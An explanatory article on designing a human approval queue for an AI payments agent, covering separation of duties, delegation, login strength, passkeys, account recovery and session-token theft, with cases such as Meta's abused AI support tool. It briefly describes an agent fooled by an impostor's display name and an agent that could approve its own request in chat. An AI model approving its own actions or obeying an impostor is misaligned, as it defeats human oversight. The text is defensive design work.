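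Step Functions can't catch the mistake. According to *SendTaskSuccess*, AWS's reference page for the command that reports success, a request has two fields of its own, the token and an output, and no field for the approver. The listed errors cover invalid tokens, invalid output, closed tasks and problems with encryption keys, but not an approver who lacks permission to approve the item. An application can put Ben's name in the output, and Step Functions will accept it without checking.

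Some published examples don't identify the reviewer at all. In AWS's tutorial *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the reviewer receives an email with separate links to approve and reject, and clicking either one continues the workflow. Serverless Land's sample project *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)* uses one-click links that contain the task token. Clicking a link calls a small program, which sends the answer to Step Functions.

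A direct call to Step Functions normally needs AWS credentials as well as the token, so *i always go lambda first except for this*, from the independent newsletter AWS Fundamentals, slightly overstates the danger when it warns that anyone with the token can resume the workflow. But the program behind the email link has those credentials and uses them for whoever clicks. An assistant who reads Ben's mailbox can therefore approve the payment, and so can a colleague if Ben forwards the message to ask for an opinion. Mail filters sometimes open links to check them for malware, so if opening the link is enough to approve the payment, a filter could approve item 417 before Ben has seen it.

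These are teaching examples, and the convenience may be worth it for publishing a blog post. For payments, the link in the email should only open the item's page. Ben then logs in, and the application runs the rule and only then sends the token, which never leaves the server. Tokens can last up to a year, according to the newsletter, whose author set his to seven days. An approval queue should have its own limit. If the workflow passes an item to a second reviewer when time runs out, that reviewer must satisfy the same rule.

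### Separation of duties

Without the fifth condition, the checks so far would let Ben invent a supplier, ask the agent to pay it and approve the payment himself. This condition applies separation of duties, the rule that no one person may complete a sensitive process alone. Accountants used the rule long before computers. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that it was one of the two main controls on fraud and error in commercial systems, the other being that only approved procedures may change data.

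Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase, in which different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorise payment. A false invoice won't match the other records unless several employees conspire. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing people at random for a task, so that conspirators can't count on working together. This is another reason to let the coordinator pick the approver.

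Static separation applies when the company assigns roles. In the proposed standard, the company names a set of roles and a number *n*, and nobody may have *n* or more roles from the set. With two roles and *n* = 2, nobody can have both the role that requests spending and the role that approves it. Ferraiolo and colleagues also describe a purchasing process with four roles, where nobody may hold three. Sandhu and colleagues add a less common rule for permissions. For instance, the accounts manager and the purchasing manager should never both have permission to issue cheques, or separating the two people achieves little.

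Many systems let a senior role inherit the permissions of the roles below it, which can defeat the separation rule. For example, a finance director placed above both "payment requester" and "payment approver" would receive both sets of permissions. Ferraiolo and colleagues apply the rule to inherited roles as well, so the director could sit above only one of the two. Sandhu and colleagues prefer to let each organisation decide whether a senior role can be an exception.

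Strict static rules are hard to apply in a small company, where the only two people who understand invoices may each have to request some payments and approve others. Dynamic separation lets someone hold both roles but restricts how they use them. In an example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a cashier who is also a supervisor must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor.

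But their formal definition covers only one session at a time, so Ben could request a payment in the morning, log out, and approve it in a new session after lunch. An approval queue needs a rule based on each item's history, so that whoever requested item 417 may not approve it in any role or session. Nash and Poland studied a widely used product for protecting financial transactions and described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the US government's security criteria of the time couldn't enforce by themselves. Standard role systems still don't meet this long-standing need.

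An AI agent makes it harder to say who the requester is. If the record for item 417 names the payment agent as the requester, every human approver is a different principal, and the ban on approving one's own request never applies. Ben could tell the agent to pay an invoice and then approve the payment himself. The coordinator therefore has to record the person whose instruction started the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a human principal. But the agent may have acted on an invoice it found in a shared mailbox, without anyone's instruction. The nearest person is then whoever set up the agent or added the supplier, and the company has to choose which of them counts as the requester.

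Some common products assume that the requester and the approver are the same person. In one option AWS describes for its Bedrock agents, the agent pauses and the application asks the user to confirm the action. AWS considers this a better fit when the end user is also the approver. The confirmation works well for catching an agent's misunderstanding of what Ben wanted, but it doesn't stop Ben from approving his own improper request.

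### Keeping Dev out of Ben's role

If Dev could assign roles, he could give himself the senior approver role, approve item 417 and remove the role again, all without stealing anything. Every condition in the rule would be true when the rule ran, except perhaps the limit, which he could probably change too.

Letting an administrator like Dev add people to existing roles is dangerous in an approval queue, because he can add himself to a role that approves items. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations which found it desirable for administrators to have this power without being able to create roles or change what they allow. That makes sense for routine staffing, but those limits don't prevent Dev from giving himself approval rights.

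Sandhu and colleagues keep administrative roles and permissions separate from ordinary ones. If a company also bars anyone from holding both kinds of role, administrators can manage access but can't use the privileges they grant. Clark and Wilson similarly require that a person who certifies who may run a procedure has no right to run it. The payments company's software must therefore refuse to give an approver role to anyone who administers roles.

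Mutual exclusion applies only to accounts, though, so Dev could get around it by creating a second account under another name and making that account an approver. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation fails if one person has two user identifiers. Dev should therefore not be able to create accounts. A personnel system, for example, could create one for each employee instead.

The company can also make the approver role harder to grant than to remove. The security officer should be able to remove Ben's role immediately, because the company may urgently need to stop him. Adding an approver should require a second person, and the new role might apply only to items that enter the queue afterwards. Then, even if Dev persuaded someone to make him an approver for a legitimate-sounding reason, he couldn't decide the payment he had in mind, because it was already in the queue. These rules don't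 stop an administrator who can edit the database directly.

### Delegation and emergencies

When Ben goes on holiday, somebody else has to approve the larger payments. If the coordinator offers no convenient way to arrange this, Ben may give a colleague his password, and the records will then show her decisions as his. A proper delegation gives her temporary authority under her own name. The coordinator should record that she decided on Ben's behalf, end the delegation on a set date and stop her from passing the authority on.

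Delegation must not become a way round the other rules. Ben can't pass on a limit higher than his own, and he shouldn't be able to choose someone who requested the payment. If Ben requested item 417, a delegate who approved it would be using his authority to approve his own request, so the coordinator should apply the fifth condition to both Ben and the delegate. The company also needs to decide whether Ben may choose Ana, whose ordinary limit presumably reflects a judgement about her experience.

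A reviewer who gives a standing approval delegates later decisions to the machine. The reviewer approves a pattern once, and later actions that match it go ahead without another review. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each grant covers a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and if the company can audit and revoke it. AWS advises against grants that cover every future operation of a type. "Pay the office rent of €3,200 to this account each month" would be a reasonable standing approval for Ben to give, but "pay this landlord" would let the agent pay any amount.

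An emergency override lets someone act outside the normal rules in a situation that no advance arrangement covers, and explain later. It is often called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. The slides from UT Austin recommend either two people or a break-glass procedure for irreversible actions such as deleting data. They require stronger identity checks, logging and a review afterwards for the break-glass procedure.

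An override should waive as little as possible. For the payments company, it might let Ben exceed his limit or proceed without a second approver, but it shouldn't let anyone act anonymously or give Dev an approver's powers. The override should expire within hours and alert other people at once, while they can still stop the payment. Someone who didn't use it should do the review.

The company should also ask whether it needs an override for payments. Making a supplier wait until Monday is an inconvenience, but an override gives a thief another route to try. The case for an override is much stronger where delay does harm, as in a hospital or a power station. Stopping an action rarely requires an override, because the company can give many people the right to do it from the start.

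### What a second approver adds

Requiring two approvals protects against a single stolen account, but how much it helps depends on what the accounts have in common. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten people may approve large payments, and an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining control of each account over some period, independently of the others.

The chance that all ten accounts stay safe is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the attacker has an 18.3% chance of controlling at least one. This is the company's risk if any one of the ten can release a payment. The chance of controlling exactly one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%, which leaves a 1.6% chance of controlling two or more. Requiring any two accounts to agree therefore reduces the risk to about one eleventh of what it was.

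A single event, such as a flaw in the shared login service or the theft of an administrator's account that can reset everyone's password, could also compromise all ten accounts together. If the chance of such an event is 1%, the chance of controlling two or more accounts rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0162, or 2.6%.

| What the attacker needs | Independent risks only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
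| Any one of ten accounts | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Any two of ten accounts | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| One named account | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Two named accounts | 0.04% | 1.04% |

The shared cause hardly changes the risk when one approval is enough, but it raises the risk by about 60% when any two accounts must approve. It has the greatest effect when two named accounts must approve. Adding a second named approver cuts the risk by a factor of 50 without the shared cause but only by a factor of about three with it, because nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the event that defeats both people at once.

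The table also shows the risk of a large pool. An attacker who needs any one of ten accounts is nine times as likely to succeed as one who needs Ben's. A company might therefore get more protection from sending each item to one or two named people than from letting any two of ten approve it, although it then needs delegation for when they are away. The two approvers should also have as few dependencies in common as possible. If Dev can reset both passwords, Dev is still a single point of failure.

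The calculation covers only stolen accounts. It doesn't measure whether the second person reads the invoice, and they may read it less carefully if they see that Ben has already approved it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Article 26 doesn't prescribe roles, limits or a queue, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

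Authority here plausibly means more than permission in the software. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. An employee whose manager punishes every refusal hardly has that authority, even if the software lets her refuse. A coordinator can help to show that an overseer had the formal right to intervene on a given day, but not that she felt free to use it.

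Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The organisation may not act on a match or base a decision on it unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

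The two-person requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The exception covers many of the most likely users of the technology, so the requirement may apply to fewer systems than its wording first suggests.

Under the Act's recitals, the two people may come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. A coordinator that supports this rule should at least ensure that the two confirmations come from different people, not just different accounts. Hiding the first answer until the second person has decided would be a sensible way to keep the checks separate, though the Act doesn't require it.

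These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the payments company would probably have no duty under either article to give item 417 to Ben or to find a second person to check his answer.

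## How does the coordinator know who is deciding?

The rule for item 417 assumes that the person using Ben's session is Ben, so all its checks depend on the login.

People log in with an authenticator, such as a password, a phone or a small hardware key. Companies often judge a login by how many factors it uses: something the user knows, something they have, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. But a second factor helps only if an attacker who has the first still can't get it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a password and a one-time code amount to a single factor if the user types both into the same fake page.

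### One test for five kinds of login

A more useful test is whether an impostor can log in as Ben after deceiving him or reading the codes sent to him. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, calls a login phishing-resistant only if it withstands the deception "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Training Ben to spot fake pages therefore doesn't make his login phishing-resistant. The definition applies whether an email or a search result led him to the page.

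Passwords fail the test because a fake page captures a long password as easily as a short one, and the thief can use it until Ben changes it.

A code that arrives by email or text expires quickly, but a fake page can pass it to the real site while it still works. Someone who can read Ben's messages may not need to deceive him. NIST bars sending login codes by email, although it allows emailed codes for confirming an address or recovering an account. It restricts codes sent over the telephone network, so an organisation that uses them has to offer an alternative, warn its users and plan for a replacement. The organisation should also check for a recent change of SIM card or phone carrier before sending a code, because either could mean someone else now receives Ben's texts.

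An authenticator app calculates each code on the phone from a stored secret, usually combined with the time, so there is no message to intercept. Ben can still type the code into a fake page. The coordinator needs a copy of the secret to check the code, so anyone who steals that copy can calculate Ben's codes too. Guessing is a much smaller risk, because NIST allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code a chance of about 1 in 10,000.

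A push prompt asks Ben on his phone whether he is trying to log in. An attacker who has his password can trigger repeated prompts until Ben accepts one to make them stop, which is known as authentication fatigue. NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask the user to compare two numbers and tap "approve", because people tap without comparing. The user now has to transfer a number from one device to the other, and choosing it from a short list doesn't count. This prevents an absent-minded tap, but a fake page can relay the right number, so the method still isn't phishing-resistant.

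Fatigue is a particular concern in an approval queue because Ben's job already consists of pressing "approve" on things that software sends him. If a login prompt looks like another decision item, he could approve it by mistake. The company should make the two look different. It should also limit how many login prompts he can receive, as NIST recommends.

The table assumes that the impostor already has Ben's password wherever the method is a second step.

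| Login method | Can an impostor get in by deceiving Ben? | Can an impostor get in by reading the delivery channel? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, until Ben changes it | There is no delivery channel |
| Emailed code | Yes, while the code is valid | Yes, from his mailbox |
| Texted code | Yes, while the code is valid | Yes, for example by taking over his phone number |
| Authenticator app | Yes, while the code is valid | There is no message to read, but the coordinator's copy of the secret would be enough |
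| Push prompt | Yes | No, someone has to answer it on his phone |
| Passkey | No | No, the messages contain nothing reusable |

NIST bases its judgement on how the protocols work. The company can use that judgement to learn which attacks a method stops, but not how many account thefts it would prevent by switching from texted codes to passkeys.

### Why a passkey resists a fake page

A passkey is a private key on Ben's device that signs login challenges for one particular site. The standard behind it is called WebAuthn. Ben registers a passkey as follows:

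1. He logs in by a method the company already trusts and asks to add a passkey.
2. The coordinator's server sends his browser a random challenge and the name of the site, say approvals.example.
3. The browser checks that the page really comes from that site, then passes the request to the authenticator in Ben's phone or hardware key.
4. Ben unlocks the authenticator with a fingerprint or PIN. It creates two matching keys for this site: a private key that can sign messages, and a public key that can check the signatures but can't make them.
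5. The authenticator keeps the private key, and the server stores the public key with Ben's account.

When he next logs in, the server has to establish that whoever is asking holds the private key:

1. The server sends a new random challenge, *c*.
2. The browser writes a short record, *d*, which contains *c* and the address of the page that asked for the login.
3. Ben unlocks the authenticator. It prepares some data of its own, *a*, which identifies the site and includes two flags. One flag shows that somebody was present, and the other that the device verified them, for example by fingerprint.
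4. The authenticator signs both parts:

   signature = Sign(private key, *a* ‖ H(*d*))

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H reduces the record to a short value that changes if anything in the record changes.
5. The server checks the signature with Ben's public key. It also checks that *c* is the challenge it just sent, that the address in *d* is its own, and that the flags meet the company's policy.

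Suppose a convincing email brings Ben to approvals-login.example, which looks exactly like the real page. His browser has no passkey for that site. If the fake page asks for the passkey for approvals.example, the browser refuses because the page belongs to a different site. Even if the impostor obtained a signature over the real server's challenge, the signed record would contain the fake address, and the server would reject it. As Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator*, this protection works because the browser supplies the address, not the user. A six-digit code isn't tied to a site, so it works for whoever enters it first.

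An observer gains little by recording the login either, because the next login has a different challenge and the old signature isn't valid for it. A thief who copies the coordinator's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to sign anything.

This protection has two conditions. The server must require the flag for user verification, or a colleague who picks up Ben's hardware key could log in with it. NIST requires verifiers to treat a login without user verification as single-factor. The company must also stop accepting weaker login methods for the same account. If the page still offers "send me a text instead", an impostor can choose that option and bypass Ben's passkey.

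NIST recognises one stronger design, which ties the login to the particular encrypted connection as well as to the site's name. This stops even an impostor who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the coordinator's address. US government smart cards work this way. For the payments company, passkeys are probably the better choice, since browsers already support them and fraudulently obtaining a certificate is much harder than making a fake page.

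A passkey protects the login, but an attacker may still steal the session afterwards. An ordinary passkey login also doesn't show which payment Ben means to approve.

### NIST's three levels

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025) is the current revision of NIST's login standard, SP 800-63B-4. It defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs), which NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* describes as giving basic, high and very high confidence that the person logging in controls the account's authenticators.

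| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Optional | The service must offer it and should encourage it | Mandatory |
| Private key can leave the device | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explicit action by the user at login | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Time until a new login | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

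A service at AAL2 must offer a phishing-resistant login method, but its users may still log in with a password and a texted code. A supplier who says that its approval software "meets AAL2" may therefore be selling a login that a fake page can defeat. US federal agencies must require their own staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant logins to reach federal systems.

AAL3 also excludes synced passkeys, because it requires the private key to stay inside protected hardware. A cloud service copies a synced passkey's private key between devices, so Ben can keep using the passkey when he buys a new phone. It resists fake pages as well as any other passkey, but the key is only as safe as the cloud account used to copy it.

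The guidelines cover people who use US government services, so the payments company can choose its own levels. It should base them on the harm someone could do with a stolen account.

Ana needs AAL2, with a passkey as the only method the coordinator accepts. She handles small invoices all day, and logging in again after every 15-minute break would encourage her to look for shortcuts. A synced passkey is reasonable for her too. But a thief who got into her account could approve many payments of just under €10,000, so this choice makes sense only if the coordinator also limits her daily total.

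Ben needs AAL3, because one approval in his name can release €100,000. He probably opens the queue a few times a day, so the short timeout is only a minor inconvenience. He should have a hardware key and a spare.

Dev also needs AAL3, although he can't approve any payments, because an intruder in his account would gain his control over the queue and perhaps the database. The security officer needs it too, to protect the roles and limits. A company that sets login strength by payment limit would give these two accounts its weakest protection.

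### Replacing Ben's passkey

An impostor who can't use Ben's passkey may try to add another one to his account. NIST's guidance to the previous revision, *B.5 Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, treats adding a passkey as more sensitive than a routine login because an undetected attack can give the attacker lasting access. The procedures for adding and replacing passkeys therefore need as much protection as the login.

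The first passkey is a special case, since a new employee has nothing to log in with yet. The company could check Ben's identity in person and hand him the hardware key on his first day. If it emails him a setup link instead, anyone who reads the email first can register as Ben, and that person's later logins will pass every cryptographic check.

When an authenticator is added later, NIST requires a login at the highest level the account supports or the level at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. An impostor who gets into Ben's account at AAL2 can't add an AAL3 key, but might be able to add a synced passkey for AAL2. The coordinator therefore has to record each key's level and refuse the AAL2 passkey for item 417. It may also request attestation, signed evidence from the device's maker about where the key is stored.

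Adding a passkey on another device can involve copying a code between the two devices. NIST allows each code to be used only once, within ten minutes at most, and forbids sending it by email, but warns that an attacker could still trick the user into handing it over. The process that gives Ben a new login may therefore be vulnerable to phishing even if his existing login resists it.

If Ben loses both keys, he needs account recovery. NIST recognises four general methods: a recovery code that he saved earlier, a code sent to an address already on his account, a code sent to someone he trusts, and a repeat of the original identity check. These methods differ a lot in strength. An AAL3 account follows the same recovery rules as an AAL2 account unless the organisation originally verified the user at NIST's highest identity level, which includes an attended on-site session. A company can therefore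 buy hardware keys for its senior approvers, comply with the standard, and still leave a weaker way into their accounts.

For Ben's account, the payments company should go beyond those rules. A second key in the office safe would make recovery rare. When he needs it, he could show his identity document in person to the security officer, with another colleague confirming the change. Recognising his voice on the telephone isn't enough, and NIST doesn't allow voice comparison as a biometric login either. Dev shouldn't be able to complete a recovery alone, because he could then take over Ben's account whenever he liked.

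The coordinator should tell Ben about every new passkey and every recovery. NIST requires the notice to be sent independently of the process that added the authenticator, because otherwise an impostor could change the contact address and receive the warning instead. The user must also get a notice by post after an AAL3 account is recovered. A letter may arrive days after a fraudulent payment, so the coordinator could also tell Chloe about the recovery and block large approvals from the account for a day. If Ben really did lose his keys, a delegate can approve urgent payments in the meantime.

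### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through the recovery process, without needing the owners' passwords. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that on 31 May the company discovered a vulnerability in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Users could ask it for a password reset link. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the system didn't properly check whether the email address in a request matched the one on the account. It sent the link to the address supplied, and whoever received it could set a new password.

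The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 affected people. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been accessed by hackers. Real owners may have made some of those resets to recover their own accounts, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers the figure an upper bound. Meta's filing dates the incident from 17 April, but Telegram users had reportedly been discussing the flaw since March, so the takeovers may have begun earlier.

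Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, written before Meta's notice, reported researchers' claims that even accounts with two-factor authentication had been taken over. Meta later said that the attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Meta's version fits the mechanism it describes, since the tool replaced the password but didn't change the second factor. We can't tell from the figures how much protection the second factor gave, because Meta's count leaves out accounts that had one, and the number of failed attempts isn't public.

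Explanations of what went wrong also differ. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes hackers tricking the chatbot into helping them. Meta says the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate code path. The repair depends on which explanation is right, because making the chatbot harder to persuade would not fix a missing check in the software behind it. In the safest design, the server sends a reset link only to an address already on the account, whatever the chatbot requests.

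Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and made affected users go through extra authentication. It said it would fix the email check before bringing the tool back.

The payments company might well install a similar assistant for its own staff, so that they don't have to wait for Dev to answer the phone. The assistant can explain the recovery process and book an appointment with the security officer. It should not have permission to change a password, passkey or recovery address for anyone who can approve payments or administer the queue. Ben's passkey would not have protected against a flaw like Meta's if the assistant could also have replaced the passkey.

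### Names, addresses and a "yes" in chat

Many companies would rather answer approval requests in their existing chat program than on a separate website. But if the agent posts "Pay €48,000 to this supplier?" and someone called Ben replies "yes", nothing in that exchange verifies who Ben is.

Many chat services let users change their own display names, so a display name doesn't prove who someone is. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent caught an impostor by checking the account's user ID, but later mistook the same person for its owner because of a display name. An email address is also a poor substitute for a login. Many people may know Ben's address, so typing it into a form doesn't prove that someone is Ben.

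Kodathala and colleagues observe that the agent writes the approval question in its own chat, where anyone who can post can answer "yes". If the agent can post there under a person's account, it can approve its own request. Asking "Is that really you, Ben?" in the same chat adds no protection, because whoever controls the account can say yes again.

A chat account can still be useful if the coordinator links it to a verified person. Ben would log in to the coordinator with his passkey and start the link there. The coordinator would send him to the chat service's own login, receive the permanent IDs of his chat account and the company's workspace, and store both with his principal. It should never create the link by matching names or email addresses, since an impostor may be able to choose those.

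When Ben later presses a button in the chat, the chat service sends the coordinator his user ID with the answer. The coordinator has to verify that the message came from the chat service, for example by checking the service's signature, and that it isn't an old message sent again. It then looks up the ID and applies the whole rule for item 417 to the person it finds. The link between the ID and Ben must end when the company closes his chat account or removes him as an approver.

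With this arrangement, the approval is only as reliable as the chat login. If Ben's chat program stays logged in for weeks on an unlocked tablet, anyone who picks it up can press the button. If both systems use the company's central login service, the company can require a passkey for both, but a long chat session would still exceed the AAL3 time limits.

The company could reasonably let Ana approve a €40 software subscription from the chat. For item 417, a link in the chat, like one in an email, should only open the item's page, where Ben logs in with his hardware key. Someone who had taken over his chat account would then learn that a payment is waiting but could not approve it.

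## What can someone do with a stolen session, and what limits it?

When Ben logs in, his browser receives a session token, usually a long random string in a cookie. A cookie is a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to the same site. Security engineers call the session token a bearer token because anyone who has it gets the access it grants.

A thief who copies Ben's session token into another browser doesn't need his key, PIN or fingerprint, because the token works for whoever sends it. This is true whether the session began with a passkey or a weak password. The thief can read the queue, claim item 417 and approve it, and the coordinator accepts the decision as Ben's, but the thief still can't approve a payment above Ben's limit.

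### How tokens get out

Malware is the most direct way to steal a session. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes programs that copy the cookies already in a browser, or wait for the user to log in somewhere new, and send the cookies to the attacker's server. Thieves then often trade or sell the access. A browser must be able to read its own cookies, and malware on the same machine can usually read the same files and memory. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system.

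A fake site can also get a token by passing Ben's password and code to the real coordinator and keeping the token that the coordinator sends back. Ben's passkey prevents this if the coordinator accepts no weaker login method.

Tokens also leak through diagnostic files. Support staff often ask customers for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a recording of browser traffic that helps them reproduce a fault. Okta (2023), which runs login services for other companies, warned that these files can contain cookies and session tokens that let someone impersonate a user. Server logs can also contain tokens if they record requests in full. An AI agent with access to such files could read the tokens as easily as a person could.

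Cross-site request forgery can also produce an approval that Ben never gave, without the attacker stealing or learning his session token. Suppose Ben is logged in to the coordinator and opens a malicious page in another tab. The page makes his browser send an approval to the coordinator, and the browser may attach his cookie automatically. The coordinator can set the cookie so that browsers don't attach it to requests from other sites, and can require each approval to include a random value from its own page. Tying the token to Ben's laptop wouldn't help, because the request does come from there.

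### The thefts at CircleCI and Okta

CircleCI (2023), whose service builds and tests software for other companies, reported that malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022. The company's antivirus software missed the malware, which stole the cookie for a single sign-on session. Such a session gives access to many services after one login. The intruder could then impersonate the engineer remotely, even though the engineer had used two-factor authentication.

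The engineer's job included generating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems, so the intruder could reach those systems too. On 22 December the intruder took customers' keys, tokens and settings. The data was encrypted, but the intruder had also extracted encryption keys from a running program. CircleCI first heard of a problem on 29 December, 13 days after the infection, when a customer reported suspicious activity. It shut off the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the infection.

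CircleCI then restricted access to its live systems and added more authentication steps for the employees who kept access, to guard against a stolen session. The theft also shows why ending a session may not be enough. If a thief uses Ben's session to delegate Ben's authority to another account, the delegation could outlast the session, so the coordinator has to cancel it too.

At Okta, an intruder stole session tokens from a store of customer support files instead of from a user's laptop. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that the intruder had access to the files from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder got in through a service account (an account meant for software), whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. The files belonged to 134 customers, and some were HAR files that contained session tokens.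 The intruder used those tokens to hijack the sessions of five customers.

1Password, a password-manager company and Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta first suspected that 1Password had suffered malware or phishing. Its investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they searched the logs for files opened through a support case. The intruder had gone straight to the list of files, which produced a different type of log entry. Okta found the right entries using an internet address supplied by another customer, BeyondTrust. It revoked tokens on 17 October, and again on 19 October after delayed logs showed more downloads.

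Afterwards, Okta made its own administrators log in again whenever their network changed, and offered customers the same option. This simple check makes it harder to use a stolen token from another country. It does less against a thief on the same office network, and it also makes legitimate administrators log in again when they move from the office to a train.

Neither theft involved an approval queue for an AI system, and the more recent one happened about three years ago, but attackers still steal sessions. Writing for Google in April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues call session theft a prevalent threat and say that malware has become increasingly sophisticated at collecting tokens.

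### Shorter sessions and fresh logins

The simplest defence is to make sessions expire sooner. At NIST's highest login level, which suits Ben's account, a session ends after 12 hours in total or 15 minutes without activity. The inactivity limit helps if Ben walks away from his desk, but the thief's requests also count as activity. A program that reloads the queue every ten minutes could keep the session open until the 12 hours run out.

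Cutting the total session time to one hour would help more with tokens that leak in a file, since they'd probably expire before anyone found them. A thief who is ready to act needs only a few seconds to approve item 417. Logging out ends the thief's access only if the coordinator cancels the session on its own server. If it just deletes the cookie from Ben's browser, the thief's copy still works.

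The company can instead keep the long session for reading the queue and require a new login before a large approval, an approach called step-up authentication. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9470, defines a standard way to request it. OAuth is a family of standards in which a login service issues access tokens that programs present to other services. One of the RFC's examples is a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold, which is close to what the payments company needs.

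Suppose decisions above €10,000 require a login within the last five minutes. Ben logged in an hour ago and now approves item 417:

1. The approval page sends his decision to the coordinator with its access token.
2. The coordinator sees that the login is too old. It refuses the request with the error "insufficient_user_authentication" and states its conditions: a maximum age of 300 seconds and, if it wants, a particular kind of login.
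3. The page sends Ben to the company's login service with those conditions.
4. Ben uses his hardware key, and the service issues a new access token that states when and how he logged in.
5. The page sends the decision again with the new token.
6. The coordinator checks the time and method in the token, then runs the rest of its rule.

The recorded login time must not change when software renews a token in the background. Otherwise, a thief could renew a stolen token and make Ben's old login look recent. The coordinator must also do the check in step 6 itself, because OpenID Connect, the login standard the protocol builds on, lets a login service issue a token even if it couldn't meet the requested level. Bertocci and Campbell recommend that the service return an error instead, but they don't require it.

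They also warn that the challenge in step 2 can reveal who is worth attacking. If the coordinator demands a hardware key from Ben but not from Ana, anyone who sees both replies can infer that Ben has more authority. The coordinator should therefore check that the request carries a valid token before explaining what else is missing.

The standard leaves the threshold and the time limit to each organisation. A threshold that applies only to single payments would let a thief with Ben's token approve ten payments of €9,000 without a new login. The coordinator could instead add up the payments approved since Ben last logged in and require a new login when the total passes €10,000.

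A fresh login can also help a thief who already has the token. If the coordinator only records a 14:00 login on the existing session, the thief's copy still belongs to that session and can approve large payments until 14:05. The coordinator should issue a new token at each fresh login and cancel the old one. Then, when Ben logs in again for his next large approval, any earlier copy stops working.

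### Tying a token to a key

A stolen token is less useful if the server also requires proof of a private key that stays on Ben's device. The three main ways to do this suit different kinds of software.

With mutual TLS, a program opening an encrypted connection proves that it holds a private key, and the server accepts the token only over a connection that uses that key. This works well between two company servers. It's more awkward if the encrypted connection ends at a separate machine in front of the coordinator, because that machine must reliably report to the coordinator which key the program used.

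With DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the program uses its private key to sign a short statement for each request. The statement contains the address the program is calling, the type of request and the time, and is sent with the token. A stolen token is useless without the key. But the statement doesn't normally cover the content of the request, so it isn't evidence that Ben approved €48,000 and not some other amount.

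The newest option for browser cookies is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025), a white paper from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, treats DBSC for browser cookies and DPoP for OAuth as protection after a strong login, not as a replacement for it.

The *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* from W3C, the web standards body, describes how DBSC works. After Ben logs in, the coordinator asks his browser to register the session. The browser creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected hardware and sends the public key to the coordinator. The coordinator then issues a short-lived cookie, which lasts ten minutes in the explainer's example. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back Ben's next request while it signs a challenge from the coordinator and receives a new cookie,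 without Ben having to do anything.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires but can't renew it on another machine. This short period of exposure remains because signing every request would cause a noticeable delay. In Chrome's tests, the security chip in a typical Windows computer took about 200 milliseconds to sign, and the slowest 5% of signatures took 600 milliseconds or more. A delay of that length is acceptable every ten minutes.

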